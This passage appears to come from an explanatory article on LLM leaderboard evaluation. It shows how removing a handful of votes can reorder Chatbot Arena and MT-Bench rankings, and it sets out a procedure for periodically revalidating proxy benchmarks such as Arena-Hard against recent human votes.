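| Ranking | Who judged | Votes to remove | Share of all votes |
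|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 Turbo from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence the rankings because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

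The researchers had to search for two votes whose removal would change the leader, and they found them because the top two models were almost tied. Readers can already see such ties in Arena's rank spreads. Score gaps probably also explain why MT-Bench is more stable. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and careful questions, but they also found that rankings are more stable when scores are further apart, and MT-Bench compared only six models.

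Judge models do not solve the problem, since their rankings were about as fragile as those based on human votes. A proxy should therefore not lose credit for ranking the arena's second-placed model first when the votes cannot separate the top two. Agreement with confidence, which ignores such pairs, is a fairer measure than whether the proxy ranks the arena's top model first.

A more basic objection is that votes measure what visitors like. Arena labelled more than two million claims from real conversations for an alternative ranking that also counts factual accuracy. Accuracy has a default weight of 25%, which Arena says makes an inaccurate model "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". But Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors have to switch this ranking on. The default ranking is still the right reference for predicting arena votes.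 A developer who cares more about accuracy could validate a proxy against the alternative, although no fixed weight will suit both a medical assistant and a story generator.

### Checking a proxy again

AutoEval, which uses Arena's reward model, is one example of a system that is validated regularly. In the test on newly released models, it always picked the better of two models when the true gap between them was more than 15 points. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough people have voted.

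The maker of a frozen test could repeat its validation every few months:

1. Fix the prompts, judge and instructions before looking at the new human ranking.
2. Run models released since the last check, in the same version and at the same reasoning setting as in the arena.
3. Compare them with a ranking based on recent votes, and save a dated copy of it.
4. Include a few open-weight models that were also in the previous check.

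The fourth step helps find the cause of a change. If the judge gives different scores to the same saved answers, the judge has changed. If those scores stay the same but voters now rank the models differently, the arena has changed. If the proxy still ranks the old models correctly but misranks new ones, the new models may have been trained on the test, or the test may be too easy for them.

Getting the votes is the hardest part. The public leaderboard mixes old and new votes, and Arena releases only a portion of its data, so outsiders may not be able to calculate a ranking from recent votes alone. Arena's rules also require companies to keep a newly listed model available for only 30 days. Developers can still use open-weight models after that, but they may have to pay for new votes on them.

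A reliable check also needs many models. By Fisher's method, a developer needs about 32 models in each of the two checks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.95 to 0.80. Arena added 13 models to its text leaderboard in September 2026. At that rate, collecting 32 new ones would take two or three months. Running them on Arena-Hard would cost about $150 if their answers are short and about $1,600 if they are reasoning models that generate 10,000 tokens per answer.

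Range restriction alone can lower the correlation, so it is better to track the proxy's typical error in Arena points as well. If the correlation drops but the error stays the same, the new models are probably just closer together in Arena score.
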